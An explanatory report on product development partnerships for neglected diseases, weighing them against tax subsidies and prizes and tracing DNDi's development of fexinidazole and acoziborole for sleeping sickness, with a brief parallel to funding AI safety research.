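# Product development partnerships for neglected diseases as an alternative to subsidizing firms

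## Why some diseases attract no drug research, and the ways to pay for it

A product development partnership (PDP) is a nonprofit that raises public and philanthropic money and manages the development of drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests by companies, universities and contractors. PDPs work mostly on neglected diseases, such as malaria, tuberculosis and sleeping sickness, which mainly affect people too poor for sales to repay the cost of developing a drug. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Product Development Partnerships (PDPs)*, counts more than a dozen PDPs since 1994. Governments have also tried to get drug companies to do this research by cutting their taxes, as Britain did for malaria, tuberculosis and HIV.

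### Expected revenue against expected cost

Write p for the probability that a drug succeeds, R for the revenue it would earn over its lifetime and C for the cost of developing it. A firm goes ahead if

p × R > C

Adams (2025), in *CBO's Model of Drug Development*, applies this rule to a firm's decision to begin the last and most expensive stage of testing. (The CBO, or Congressional Budget Office, estimates the cost of proposed laws for the US Congress.) The CBO adjusts both sides of the inequality for time. It discounts future revenue at 8.6 percent a year and marks up earlier spending at the same rate, because the firm could have invested the money elsewhere. A drug that only earns back what the firm spent on it therefore counts as a loss.

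Development comes in stages, and the firm can stop after any of them. In discovery, chemists and biologists look for molecules that act on the disease. In preclinical work, researchers test the promising ones in the laboratory and in animals. Phase 1 trials test which doses are safe in a small group of people, usually healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials check patients for biological activity and side effects. Phase 3 trials, which are larger and can take years, measure whether the drug works. The firm then applies to a regulator for registration, which is permission to sell the drug.

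Most drug candidates fail during development, and this attrition accounts for most of the cost of a new drug. The Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2021) describes a sample in which about 60 of every 100 drugs that entered Phase 1 went on to Phase 2, just over 20 reached Phase 3 and about 12 won approval. Average spending per drug was $28 million in Phase 1, $65 million in Phase 2 and $282 million in Phase 3, so the trials of one successful drug cost $375 million. But a firm also has to pay for trials of the drugs that fail, which brings the cost to a little over $1 billion per approval. Preclinical work adds $474 million, much of it for molecules that never enter or complete trials. Development takes around ten and a half years in all.

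These are averages from large companies, and other estimates of the cost per drug range from under $1 billion to over $2 billion. The chances of success may also have fallen. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 percent as the usual industry benchmark for success in clinical development, while Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* puts the rate for 2014 to 2023 at 6.7 percent, with the lowest success rate in Phase 2.

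For the earlier stages, Adams works backwards from the last one. A firm thinking of starting Phase 2 asks what profit it could expect from Phase 3, and counts that profit as zero in every case where it would choose to stop. With subscripts for the phases and E for an expected value, the rule is

p₂ × E[max(p₃R − C₃, 0)] > C₂

Because a firm can stop partway, it will sometimes start on a drug that would lose money on average if it had to finish. This helps with drugs whose revenue is uncertain, but when everyone already knows that R is small, the term in brackets is zero and the firm never begins.

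### The missing market

A firm whose drug has passed Phase 2 faces an average Phase 3 bill of $282 million and a bit under a 60 percent chance of approval, so it needs to expect roughly $490 million in lifetime revenue if the drug is approved. That is hard to earn from a disease like sleeping sickness, a parasitic infection that tsetse flies spread in sub-Saharan Africa. *Product Development Partnerships* (Taylor and Smith, 2020) reports 1,447 new cases of its main form in 2017. At that rate, there would be about 29,000 patients over twenty years, and the firm would have to collect some $17,000 from each. Trials for such a disease would probably cost far less than average, but even at a tenth of the cost the price would be $1,700, and the patients are among the poorest people in the world. As one would expect from these incentives, after doctors got melarsoprol, a dangerous drug, in 1949,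 they waited 41 years for companies to produce another for the late stage of the disease.

A shortage of patients is not the main reason some diseases attract no drug research. Drug companies now earn a good deal from medicines for rare conditions in rich countries, where insurers pay high prices. Ridley, acting head of the Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV) around the time of its launch in 1999, put the number of malaria cases at 300 to 500 million a year. Yet most research-based companies had withdrawn from tropical diseases by then.

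*Drugs for neglected diseases* (Trouiller, Torreele and colleagues, 2001) reports that North America, Europe and Japan made up 82.4 percent of the world drug market by value in 1999, while Africa and Asia, with more than two-thirds of the world's people, made up 10.6 percent. Patents could not fix this, because the monopoly price they let a firm charge is worth little if the buyers have no money. Where buyers have a little money, that price puts the drug out of reach of many of them.

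Trouiller and colleagues also disputed the industry's usual explanation that drugs cost too much to develop. They thought a single product might cost only $30 million to $50 million, excluding failures and overheads, and pointed out that the industry was among the most profitable in the world. In their account, the large companies had set themselves a minimum of $200 million to $300 million in sales per drug per year and regarded anything smaller as a waste of effort. Leaving out failures seems too generous, since nobody knows in advance which projects will fail. But the disagreement matters for policy because a government can remove much of the obstacle by sharing the cost if the problem is a high C, while cost-sharing will not be enough if R is close to nothing.

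Industry executives acknowledged this. Daniel Vasella, then chief executive of Novartis, told the Financial Times, "You can't expect for-profit organization[s] to do this on a large scale" (reprinted in *One step forward, one step sideways?*).

The best-known evidence for the missing market comes from *Drug development for neglected diseases* (2002), in which a team again led by Trouiller examined the 1,393 new chemical entities (drugs whose active molecule no regulator has approved before) that came to market between 1975 and 1999. Sixteen of them were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, with 13 for tropical diseases and three for tuberculosis.

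The original count of 16 drugs is probably too low. Cohen, Dibner and Wilson (2010), in *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases*, repeated the count by the same method and found 32, of which 20 were for tropical diseases. They also found that five of the original 16 had not won approval in the period. Still, 32 out of 1,393 is only 2.3 percent, and Cohen and colleagues agreed that the period was a bad one by either count.

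Their recount also complicates a strict reading of the inequality, because it shows that firms did develop some drugs for the poor. Using a broader list of diseases, they found 46 products, and private companies had paid for the clinical development of 38 of them. This is partly because some of the molecules had another market. Malan, Lasseur and colleagues (2024), in *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development*, note that eflornithine, the sleeping sickness drug that finally followed melarsoprol, began as a cancer drug, as did miltefosine, which doctors now use against the parasitic disease leishmaniasis. Research for richer patients sometimes produces something useful for poorer ones, but nobody can plan on it.

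### Push and pull funding

A failed inequality is not in itself a reason for public spending, since plenty of drugs are not worth developing. The case for it needs a second inequality. Let V be the value of the drug to society, including to patients who can't pay. Public money makes sense where

p × V > C > p × R

The Congressional Budget Office essentially proposes that for the government to fund vaccine research, the expected value to society must exceed the cost, even though the expected return to investors does not.

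There are two ways to close the gap. Push funding pays for research while it is going on, and so lowers C for the firm. Pull funding rewards a finished product, and so raises R. The main options are these:

- Grants pay a company or university directly for a particular piece of research.
- Tax subsidies cut a firm's tax bill in proportion to what it spends on research that qualifies.
- Rewards for finished products include prizes, promises to buy the product at a set price, and legal privileges that a firm can sell.
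- Nonprofit developers take donors' money and run the development themselves, usually with companies as partners.

A tax subsidy is a weak incentive to develop a drug that would earn almost nothing. If the government bears a fraction s of the cost, the firm's rule becomes p × R > (1 − s) × C. The US Orphan Drug Act gives a tax credit for trials of drugs for rare diseases, which Congress cut in 2017 from 50 percent of the cost to 25 percent. At 25 percent, the firm in the Phase 3 example needs to expect about $370 million in revenue instead of $490 million. That is enough to make a drug worth developing if it was already close to profitable. For a disease with almost no revenue, the credit would have to cover almost the whole cost before a profit-seeking firm would invest. Trouiller and colleagues wanted an international treaty on neglected diseases to include tax credits of this kind, but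 thought the treaty would have to go well beyond them.

Pull funding has the opposite problem. The firm gets the money only if it succeeds, so the risk of failure reduces the reward's value in advance. Since 2008 the United States has given a priority review voucher to firms that win approval for certain neglected-disease drugs. The holder can use the voucher to get a faster review of another drug, or sell it. Sullivan (2025), in *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*, puts its value at about $100 million and argues that, after adjusting for risk, this is too little to support work before the middle or end of Phase 2. At the general success rate of 6.7 percent from the start of Phase 1 to approval, a $100 million voucher is worth $6.7 million to a firm starting Phase 1, before any allowance for the wait. That is less than the $28 million cost of an average Phase 1 programme.

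The Congressional Budget Office suggests that direct funding suits research with a high risk of failure and a return too low for investors, but the funder can't see the firm's true costs and may overpay. A promise to buy, which is a form of pull funding, works better where the government would want the product in quantity anyway, or where there are many possible approaches and nobody knows which is best. A government can use both. In the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, five of the seven companies took money up front for research and trials, and six signed advance-purchase agreements. Ridley also expected the best use of public funds to be some combination, although he found few working examples of pull funding around 1999.

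A product development partnership (PDP) is a kind of push funding, because donors pay while the work is under way. It differs from a tax credit in who chooses the project. A firm still picks the drug that will be most profitable after the credit. A nonprofit can choose drugs for their value to health rather than their revenue, so it can take on one that will never make money.

### The founding of the partnerships

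The first PDP came out of a meeting about HIV vaccines. In March 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, invited 24 scientists, officials and company representatives to its conference centre at Bellagio in Italy. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *An Alarming New Illness Emerges*, they estimated that the world had spent over $6 billion on HIV prevention and care in 1993 but only $160 million on vaccine work. Companies did not know how many people would take a vaccine, what price they could charge or whether governments would help with production. *Our Story*, by the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative (IAVI), reports that few vaccine candidates were in development and none addressed the epidemics of developing countries, where the burden was greatest. The participants agreed to start a new organization, which opened as IAVI in 1996 with $2.5 million from the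 foundation. It has contributed a good deal to HIV science, but there is still no vaccine.

MMV followed on 3 November 1999, with $4 million in seed money from the Swiss, British and Dutch governments, the World Bank and the Rockefeller Foundation, according to its tenth-anniversary book. Ridley thought that companies could develop drugs but had no reason to work on malaria, while public institutions still paid for basic science but mostly did not know how to turn it into a registered product. MMV aimed to register one new antimalarial every five years, which Ridley thought would keep pace with the parasite's growing resistance to old drugs. Its first call for proposals drew 101 applications. Each of the three main projects it chose had a large drug company as a partner, which suggests that firms were willing to work on malaria once someone else bore much of the cost.

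The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1999 and used part of the award to explore a nonprofit model for drug development. In 2003 it founded the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) with public research institutes in India, Brazil and Kenya, the Malaysian health ministry, the Institut Pasteur in France and WHO's tropical disease research programme (DNDi, *15 Years of Needs-Driven Innovation for Access*). DNDi has no laboratories or factories and works through partners.

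In 2016 WHO and DNDi created the Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP), which became a separate Swiss foundation in 2018. Although people in rich countries need antibiotics too, GARDP traces its origin to the same weak commercial incentive. Drug companies were leaving the field because the risks had come to outweigh the rewards, and about 30 years had passed without a new class of antibiotic.

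All of these organizations depend on donor funding. Sullivan, who works for a nonprofit drug developer, writes that funding for PDPs has been flat or falling for years. In June 2026, DNDi, MMV and GARDP signed an agreement to explore pooling staff expertise and resources, and GARDP (2026) cited cuts in foreign aid as part of the reason.

Society can support research that the market will not fund by lowering firms' costs or by paying an organization whose purpose is that research. A tax credit makes use of companies that already have laboratories and staff, but it may subsidize work they would have done anyway, and it prompts new research only where that research was already close to profitable. A nonprofit can pursue research that offers no profit, provided that donors keep funding it and companies keep cooperating.

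The same choice now comes up for AI safety research, which tries to find and reduce the dangers of advanced AI systems, because much of its benefit goes to people who will never pay a developer for it. Some proposals would give tax credits for this work to the companies that train the most capable AI models, while independent nonprofits already do part of it with donated money.

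## How a partnership takes a drug from an old compound to patients

DNDi has worked on sleeping sickness since it opened in 2003, and the two new drugs it has developed, fexinidazole and acoziborole, show a PDP's job from start to finish. Two forms of a parasite called a trypanosome cause the disease in people. The gambiense form, in west and central Africa, causes about 98 percent of cases and takes a little over two years to kill. The rhodesiense form, in eastern and southern Africa, is rarer and kills faster. In the early stage, the parasites live in the blood and lymph and cause fever and headaches. Later they cross into the brain, and the patient becomes confused, cannot sleep normally, falls into a coma and dies. A drug for the late stage therefore has to reach the brain.

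When DNDi started, many doctors still treated late-stage sleeping sickness with melarsoprol, which contains arsenic. *Fexinidazole* (Torreele, Bourdin Trunz and colleagues, 2010) reports that the treatment killed about 5 percent of patients and, in some regions, failed in up to 30 percent. Eflornithine was safer but required 56 slow infusions over 14 days, which was difficult for rural hospitals to provide.

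DNDi's quickest option was to improve on eflornithine. With Médecins Sans Frontières and other partners, it tested eflornithine together with nifurtimox, a pill for another parasitic infection. The combination, known as NECT, cut the infusions to 14, and WHO added it to its list of essential medicines in 2009. But patients still needed a hospital bed and trained nurses. They also needed a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor draws fluid from the spine with a needle, to find out which stage of the disease they had reached.

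### Writing the target product profile

A PDP starts by writing a target product profile, which lists the properties a drug must have to be useful to its patients. Taylor and Smith, who interviewed staff at DNDi and its partners, describe how DNDi agrees these profiles with outside experts and, where it can, with patient representatives. For sleeping sickness it worked with the HAT Platform, a network of national control programmes and researchers that it helped to set up in 2005. (HAT stands for human African trypanosomiasis, the medical name of the disease.)

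The profile gives an ideal and an acceptable value for each property. DNDi wanted a drug that would ideally cure at least 95 percent of patients, measured 18 months after treatment, in a course of seven days or less, though it would accept 14 days. The drug should preferably be a pill that worked in both stages, so that patients could skip the lumbar puncture. It should also keep for more than three years in a hot, humid climate, with one year as the minimum. DNDi also set a target price in advance. The ideal was under €30 a course and the acceptable limit was €100, or up to €200 if the drug was very good in other ways.

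Companies also write such profiles, but with paying customers in mind. In this partnership, nobody asked how much the drug would earn, and the people who would use it set the requirements.

The profile can be too demanding. Bernhard, Kaiser and colleagues (2022), in *Fexinidazole for Human African Trypanosomiasis, the Fruit of a Successful Public-Private Partnership*, point out that fexinidazole was acceptable on every measure but outstanding on none, and that a stricter standard would have excluded it.

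### Finding a compound

DNDi looked for old compounds first. It settled on the nitroimidazoles, a chemical family that includes the common antibiotic metronidazole, because several of them were already known for killing trypanosomes. From 2005 it collected samples from companies, universities and retired chemists around the world. The Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute (Swiss TPH) in Basel then tested them against the parasite and against rat cells. For each compound, the researchers measured the concentration that cut the survival of each by half, and compared the two:

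selectivity = concentration for rat cells ÷ concentration for parasites

A high number means that a dose can kill the parasite and spare the patient. Bernhard and colleagues, who work at the institute, give the results for just over 800 compounds:

- 80 were active against the parasite.
- 35 of those had a selectivity above 100.
- 8 cured mice of an early-stage infection when given by mouth.
- 4 cured mice whose brains were infected.

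DNDi chose fexinidazole from the last four, partly because it seemed unlikely to damage DNA.

Fexinidazole was by then thirty years old. Chemists at Hoechst, a German company that is now part of the French firm Sanofi, made it in the 1970s as one of several hundred possible drugs against parasites. It cured infected mice, but Hoechst changed its strategy in the 1980s and dropped the project. Heinz Hänel had worked on the compound there as a student and was now at Sanofi. *Innovative Partnerships for the Elimination of Human African Trypanosomiasis* (Neau, Hänel and colleagues, 2020) describes how he searched the old Hoechst archives and found the recipe, the animal data and a few milligrams of the substance.

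Fexinidazole failed the Ames test, in which researchers expose bacteria to a chemical and count the mutations to see whether it damages DNA and so may cause cancer. Torreele and colleagues note that drug developers had long treated a clear failure as a reason to stop, except with drugs for terminal diseases, and they had already dropped an earlier nitroimidazole for sleeping sickness at this stage.

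DNDi's scientists investigated why the drug had failed the bacterial test. The bacteria have an enzyme that turns nitroimidazoles into highly reactive molecules, which then damage DNA. Trypanosomes have a similar enzyme, which is probably why the drug kills them, but animals have no such enzyme. When the researchers repeated the test with bacteria that lacked the enzyme, most of the effect went away. They then looked for DNA damage in human blood cells, mouse bone marrow and rat liver, and found none. These results were enough for DNDi to go ahead. It had picked its candidate by early 2007, about two years after the search began, and tests in people started in September 2009.

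Acoziborole came from newer chemistry. In 2008 Anacor, a small Californian biotech company working on boron compounds called benzoxaboroles, approached DNDi with a promising series. A compound that kills parasites in a dish is rarely good enough to be a drug, so chemists make many variants to find one that is stronger, safer and better absorbed. According to *New Drugs for Human African Trypanosomiasis*, DNDi hired Scynexis, an American company, to do this, and particularly to find a drug that would reach the brain and stay there long enough to cure the late stage. Pace University in New York also took part. In 2009 DNDi moved one of the variants, now called acoziborole, into preclinical work.

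### Choosing and stopping projects

DNDi itself chooses which projects to take on and which to move to the next stage. *Selecting for success in the field* describes the decision tables it uses, which are based on the target product profile. Donors have some influence because they can stop paying, but DNDi tries to take no more than a quarter of its budget from any one of them. Taylor and Smith found that 47 percent of its income was unrestricted. This presumably makes it easier to drop a weak project, because the money can go to another one.

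The rules also cover backup projects. DNDi wrote a second profile for a three-day treatment for early-stage patients alone, but would develop that treatment only if a late-stage drug failed in advanced trials. If the late-stage drug worked, it would probably cure early cases too, so the early-stage treatment would not be needed.

At first DNDi advanced its candidates one at a time, but it soon followed the large drug companies and MMV in developing several at once, so that if one failed another could replace it. Drug candidates often fail, whatever the developer's mission. For sleeping sickness, the Consortium for Parasitic Drug Development, a separate public-private partnership with the same kind of mission as DNDi, was developing an oral drug called DB289 for early-stage patients. Its first studies in patients began in 2001 and its Phase 3 trial in 2005. In 2008, when the trial was nearly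 over, the researchers found that the drug could damage the kidneys, and its development ended.

Not every project gets that far. GALVmed, a PDP that develops medicines for farm animals, tried to make a vaccine against the trypanosomes that infect cattle. It hit technical difficulties at the exploratory stage and focused on drugs and diagnostic tests instead.

DNDi also kept working on acoziborole while fexinidazole was doing well in trials. Its staff did not think fexinidazole was good enough to eliminate the disease, since patients would have to take it daily for ten days. A company in this position would have had little reason to continue, because the new drug would mostly take patients from the old one.

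### Buying the laboratory work

DNDi describes itself as the conductor of a "virtual orchestra". It writes the plan, hires others to carry out each part and owns the decisions. The published papers on fexinidazole name many of the players:

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Tests on parasites and infected mice | Swiss TPH, Switzerland |
| Absorption and safety studies in animals | Accelera, Italy |
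| A study of how much drug reaches the brain in mice | BioDynamics, Britain |
| Making the active ingredient for the main trial | Sanofi-Chinoin, Hungary, and Centipharm, France |
| Making the tablets | Aptuit, Italy |
| Packing, labelling and storage | Bertin Pharma, France |
| Monitoring the trial hospitals | Swiss TPH |

Drug companies also hire contractors for much of this work, but a PDP has to buy or borrow almost everything. It pays contractors whether or not the drug succeeds, so its donors carry the risk of failure. But contracting out also lets it choose a suitable laboratory for each job, and it has no staff of chemists to keep busy when a project ends.

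A PDP can also make laboratories compete. GALVmed paid several laboratories to use different methods to search for proteins that could reveal an infection in cattle, then developed the most promising proteins into a test. One winner was the University of Dundee, which worked with a British diagnostics company that had already helped with a test for people.

The arrangement depends on someone at the PDP knowing enough to judge the contractors' results, as with the Ames test. It also depends on what services the PDP can buy. Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks* reports that DNDi had 15 pharmaceutical partners in 2015 and now has five. That has pushed it towards universities, which have much less capacity, and commercial laboratories, which are expensive.

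### Testing fexinidazole in remote hospitals

The first people to take fexinidazole were healthy men of African origin in France, in three small Phase 1 studies. These studies established the dose and showed that patients should take the drug with food. DNDi then went straight to a combined Phase 2 and Phase 3 trial, after consulting the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the American regulator on the design. WHO brought together members of African and European ethics committees to give advice, but committees in the patients' countries made the final decision.

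*Oral fexinidazole for late-stage African Trypanosoma brucei gambiense trypanosomiasis* (Mesu, Kalonji and colleagues, 2017) reports the main trial. Between 2012 and 2016, researchers enrolled 394 late-stage patients aged 15 or over at nine hospitals in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and one in the Central African Republic. They randomly assigned 264 patients to fexinidazole and 130 to NECT, giving fexinidazole to twice as many to learn more about its safety. Patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment, because fexinidazole is a pill and NECT requires infusions, but most of the statisticians did not know until the final analysis.

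To count as a success, a patient had to be alive after 18 months, with no parasites, no need for another treatment and few white blood cells in the spinal fluid. The researchers did not expect fexinidazole to beat NECT. They wanted to show that it was not much worse, and set the limit at 13 percentage points:

success with fexinidazole − success with NECT > −13 points

The success rates were 91.2 percent for fexinidazole and 97.6 percent for NECT, a difference of −6.4 percentage points. The confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well, ran from −11.2 to −1.6. Fexinidazole passed because the whole range was above −13, but the range was also entirely below zero, so fexinidazole was probably less effective than NECT. Nine patients (3 percent) died in the fexinidazole group and two (2 percent) in the NECT group.

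Most of the gap came from the sickest patients. Among those with more than 100 white blood cells per microlitre of spinal fluid, treatment succeeded in 86.9 percent of those given fexinidazole and 98.7 percent of those given NECT. DNDi also ran two studies without control groups. After a year, the success rate was 98.7 percent in the study of milder cases and 97.6 percent in the study of children.

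It can still make sense to use a slightly worse drug if it reaches more people. Let F be the share of late-stage patients who would get fexinidazole if it were the standard treatment, and N the share who would get NECT. Fexinidazole cures more people overall if

F × 0.912 > N × 0.976

or if F is at least 7 percent larger than N. This seems a low bar. In 2016 about 28 percent of the people at highest risk lived more than five hours from a clinic that could diagnose and treat them. The calculation only works if the pills really do get to those people, though, and that turned out to be harder than DNDi hoped. Neau and colleagues expected many patients to take fexinidazole at home under daily supervision. Three years later, the researchers who tested acoziborole wrote that patients on fexinidazole still had to go into hospital.

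The trial was a large undertaking for a few hundred patients. Bernhard and colleagues report that mobile teams and clinics screened over two million people to find the 749 who joined the three studies, or about 2,700 for each patient. DNDi had to renovate the hospitals and install solar panels, satellite dishes and laboratory equipment. It trained 34 doctors, 36 laboratory technicians and 63 nurses before the main trial started, and had to repeat the training as staff left. Power cuts disrupted the electronic records so often that the researchers went back to paper for the later studies. Seventeen monitors made 570 visits to check the work, some in areas with political unrest.

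DNDi paid for the trial and employed several of the people who wrote it up, which might raise concerns about bias. However, an independent board reviewed the data as they came in, and the researchers published the result in the sickest patients even though it made the drug look worse.

### Testing acoziborole without a control group

Sleeping sickness had become less common by the time acoziborole was ready for patients. *Efficacy and safety of acoziborole in patients with human African trypanosomiasis* (Kumeso, Kalonji and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that enrolled 208 people aged 15 or over at ten hospitals in the DRC and Guinea between 2016 and 2019. Each took three tablets once, on an empty stomach. One dose is enough because the drug stays in the body at parasite-killing levels for at least two months.

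The trial had no control group. The researchers estimated that they could find about 162 late-stage patients in two years. If they had split these patients between two treatments, each group would have been too small for them to conclude much, and EMA advised them to give everyone the new drug.

Of the 167 late-stage patients, 159 (95.2 percent, confidence interval 91.2 to 97.7) met the definition of success after 18 months. The eight counted as failures were three patients who relapsed, four who died of causes that the researchers judged unrelated to the drug or the disease, and one who did not come back. Excluding the last five, the success rate is 98.1 percent. Treatment succeeded in all 41 patients in earlier stages.

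The missing control group matters less here than it would for most diseases, because late-stage sleeping sickness is almost always fatal without treatment. There is no real doubt that the drug cured these people. It is harder to say whether it is as good as NECT. Kumeso and colleagues compared their result with older NECT trials, which treated different patients in different years and succeeded in 354 of 376 (94.1 percent). If anything, the comparison looks unfair to acoziborole, because its trial defined success more strictly and 77 percent of its late-stage patients were in the group with over 100 white blood cells, which had done worst on fexinidazole.

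The trial was too small to rule out uncommon side effects. Twenty-nine of the 208 patients had side effects that the researchers attributed to the drug, such as fever and weakness, and none was severe. But when no one in a group of n people has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which for 208 patients is 1.4 percent, or one person in 70. That risk would be tolerable in a drug for a fatal disease. Treating people who only might have the disease could help to stop transmission, but the same risk would be more troubling for them. WHO's advisers therefore recommended another trial in people who had tested positive for antibodies but had no visible parasites, and DNDi planned to give 900 of them acoziborole and 300 a placebo.

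### Getting approval

A drug for the DRC needs approval from the Congolese regulator, not a European one. But EMA can assess medicines for use outside the European Union through a procedure now called EU-M4all. EMA reviews the evidence with WHO and regulators from the affected countries, then gives a scientific opinion. The opinion does not permit anyone to sell the drug, but regulators with fewer staff can rely on it instead of repeating the whole review.

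Sanofi had agreed to handle registration. EMA received the fexinidazole dossier in December 2017 and gave its positive opinion on 15 November 2018. The Congolese regulator, which had taken part in the review, approved the drug within about a year. WHO prequalified fexinidazole by March 2019, after checking its quality, safety and efficacy for UN agencies and governments that supply medicines. WHO also rewrote its treatment guidelines, which recommend fexinidazole for most patients aged six or over but keep NECT for those with more than 100 white blood cells in the spinal fluid. According to DNDi (2026), EMA extended its opinion to the rhodesiense form in 2023.

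Acoziborole took longer. The last patients finished their 18 months of follow-up around September 2020, but EMA didn't give its positive opinion until February 2026, more than five years later. According to EMA's *New single-dose oral treatment for human African trypanosomiasis (sleeping sickness)*, the drug is for patients aged 12 or over who weigh at least 40 kilograms, at any stage of the gambiense form. People who have heart rhythm problems or take certain HIV drugs should not take it. Sanofi must run a further safety study now that the drug is in use. The DRC approved the drug in June 2026.

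The target product profile gives a way to judge the results:

| Property | What DNDi wanted | Fexinidazole | Acoziborole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of treatment | 7 days or less ideally, 14 at most | 10 days | One dose |
| Late-stage success at 18 months | 95% or more ideally | 91% | 95% |
| Stages | Late stage, preferably both | Both, except severe cases | Both |
| Forms of the parasite | Both | Both | Gambiense only |
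| Patients | Adults and children | From age 6 and 20 kg | From age 12 and 40 kg |

Acoziborole is the better drug for most adults, but it does not yet cover all patients. DNDi has tested it in children aged 1 to 14. Work on the rhodesiense form of the disease is still in the laboratory. *Winning the endgame against sleeping sickness* (Cal, Keller and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the drug could work against that form.

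Fexinidazole took nearly 12 years to go from selection as a candidate to the European opinion, about nine of them after the first tests in people. Acoziborole took about 17 years. Some of that time was due to running trials where patients are few and hospitals lack electricity.

### Making and supplying the drug

DNDi has no factory, so it needs a company willing to make a drug that will bring in no sales revenue. Under a 2009 agreement, DNDi took charge of developing fexinidazole, and Sanofi of producing, registering and distributing it. Sanofi donates the drug to WHO, which passes it on to national programmes, and patients pay nothing. Sanofi's charitable foundation plans to donate acoziborole in the same way. This works well as long as Sanofi wants to continue, but if it stops, governments have no obvious second supplier.

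The last step is to get the free tablets to patients. In November 2026, allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) reported that 150 doctors, nurses and laboratory technicians from 50 health facilities in two Congolese provinces had just finished three days of training on acoziborole. They learned how to find patients, decide who can take the drug and watch for side effects. The local sleeping sickness programme ran the course with DNDi's support.

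Results in ordinary hospitals can also be worse than in trials. *Use of fexinidazole in gambiense human African trypanosomiasis* examines the records of 86 patients at a hospital in South Sudan between 2018 and 2024. Among those who could have had either treatment, 23 percent of patients on fexinidazole left hospital with symptoms or died, compared with 6 percent on the older drugs. With so few patients, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason to keep tracking patients' outcomes.

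A harder problem is that sleeping sickness is becoming so rare that health workers may not recognize it. The DRC reported only 330 cases in 2024. The national programmes are starting to rely on patients going to ordinary clinics, where staff may never have seen a case, instead of sending mobile teams from village to village.

### What choosing by need achieved

Fexinidazole is good evidence that it matters who chooses the projects. Hoechst had a compound that cured mice and left it undeveloped for more than twenty years. Scientists learned more about the Ames test during that time, but nobody was likely to apply that knowledge to a drug with no market until there was an organization whose job was to look for such drugs.

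It is easy to overstate how much the new drugs have helped patients so far. Reported cases fell from 26,550 in 2000 to 977 in 2018, the year of EMA's opinion on fexinidazole, so nearly all of the decline came before either new drug was in use. Screening and older treatments, including NECT, deserve most of the credit. It is reasonable to ask whether DNDi should have spent so many years on acoziborole for a few hundred patients a year when other diseases affect millions. The best argument for doing so is that sleeping sickness has come back before. Health workers nearly eliminated it in the 1960s, but governments then lost interest, and by 1998 there were almost 40,000 reported cases and perhaps 300,000 undiagnosed ones. A single-dose pill may make it possible to eliminate the disease this time, which would be a great benefit. Otherwise, it will still be a much better treatment for a small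 number of people.

DNDi developed both drugs from companies' earlier work. Fexinidazole came from Hoechst's chemists, and acoziborole began with a compound in Anacor's library. Both companies had paid for that early chemistry for their own reasons. Between 2012 and 2018, DNDi paid nothing for 57 percent of the compounds it screened. A nonprofit can find promising compounds that companies have overlooked and develop them into treatments for patients, but it needs companies to have made those compounds first.

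## What pharmaceutical firms contribute and what they get in return

A company can help a PDP without giving it money by sharing its collection of compounds, lending chemists and trial managers, handing over old data or making the finished tablets. These in-kind contributions can save donors a great deal, but there are few good public figures for them. Eight PDPs give one example in DNDi's *Advancing Global Health Innovation Through Europe-Africa Collaboration* (2026). The Europe & Developing Countries Clinical Trials Partnership (EDCTP), a public funder of clinical trials, paid 28 percent of the cost of PAMAfrica, a malaria project. The project's consortium members covered the other 72 percent, but the figure does not separate companies from nonprofits.

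### Dividing the rights to a drug

A company that shares a compound risks losing control of something that may prove profitable. A PDP risks spending years of donors' money on a drug that the company then prices too high or stops making. Their contracts mostly address both risks by dividing the rights. The PDP gets the rights it needs for a particular disease or for poor countries, and the company keeps the rest.

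DNDi publishes template contracts and a list of "gold standard" terms, which it seeks whenever possible:

- DNDi receives a permanent, royalty-free licence to use the compound against the diseases named in the contract, and can pass that licence on to others.
- The licence covers research and manufacturing anywhere in the world.
- The final product sells at cost plus a minimal margin in every country where the disease is endemic, including the richer ones.
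- The licence is non-exclusive, so several manufacturers can learn to make the drug and compete on price.

In *DNDi Offers Model for Pandemic Accord Negotiators* (Cullinan, 2023), Michelle Childs, DNDi's director of policy advocacy, says the organization raises these issues at the start and will not sign without a solution to them. DNDi wants rights to know-how and trial results as well as patents, since another manufacturer may not be able to make the drug well from the patent alone.

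Few signed contracts are public, but the Medicines Patent Pool (2019), which collects patent licences and passes them on to other developers and manufacturers, has published one from Pfizer for sutezolid, an experimental tuberculosis drug. Pfizer lets the pool, and anyone the pool chooses, develop, make and sell the drug worldwide without paying royalties. A 2017 contract from the Medicines Patent Pool (2020) gives the TB Alliance, a PDP for tuberculosis drugs, similar rights to a compound, but only in combination with other drugs and only for preventing or treating tuberculosis.

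Contracts must also settle who owns what the partners discover together. In 2011, Sanofi agreed to bring molecules from its libraries to a three-year project with DNDi on nine tropical diseases, and the two decided to own the results jointly (Intellectual Property Watch, 2011). *Drug repurposing* describes a similar deal for early-stage candidates with Merck, which also got the chance to take successful ones through late trials and registration itself.

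Joint ownership gets complicated when many companies are involved. In 2015 DNDi started the NTD Drug Discovery Booster, in which eight companies searched for compounds against two parasitic diseases, leishmaniasis and Chagas disease. The search starts from a "seed", a compound that already shows some promise. If the seed is in the public domain or belongs to DNDi, the companies agree not to patent what they find. If it belongs to one of the companies, that company must give DNDi a non-exclusive licence to the results for those two diseases. This rule seems sensible because a company can contribute a compound without giving competitors the rights to it.

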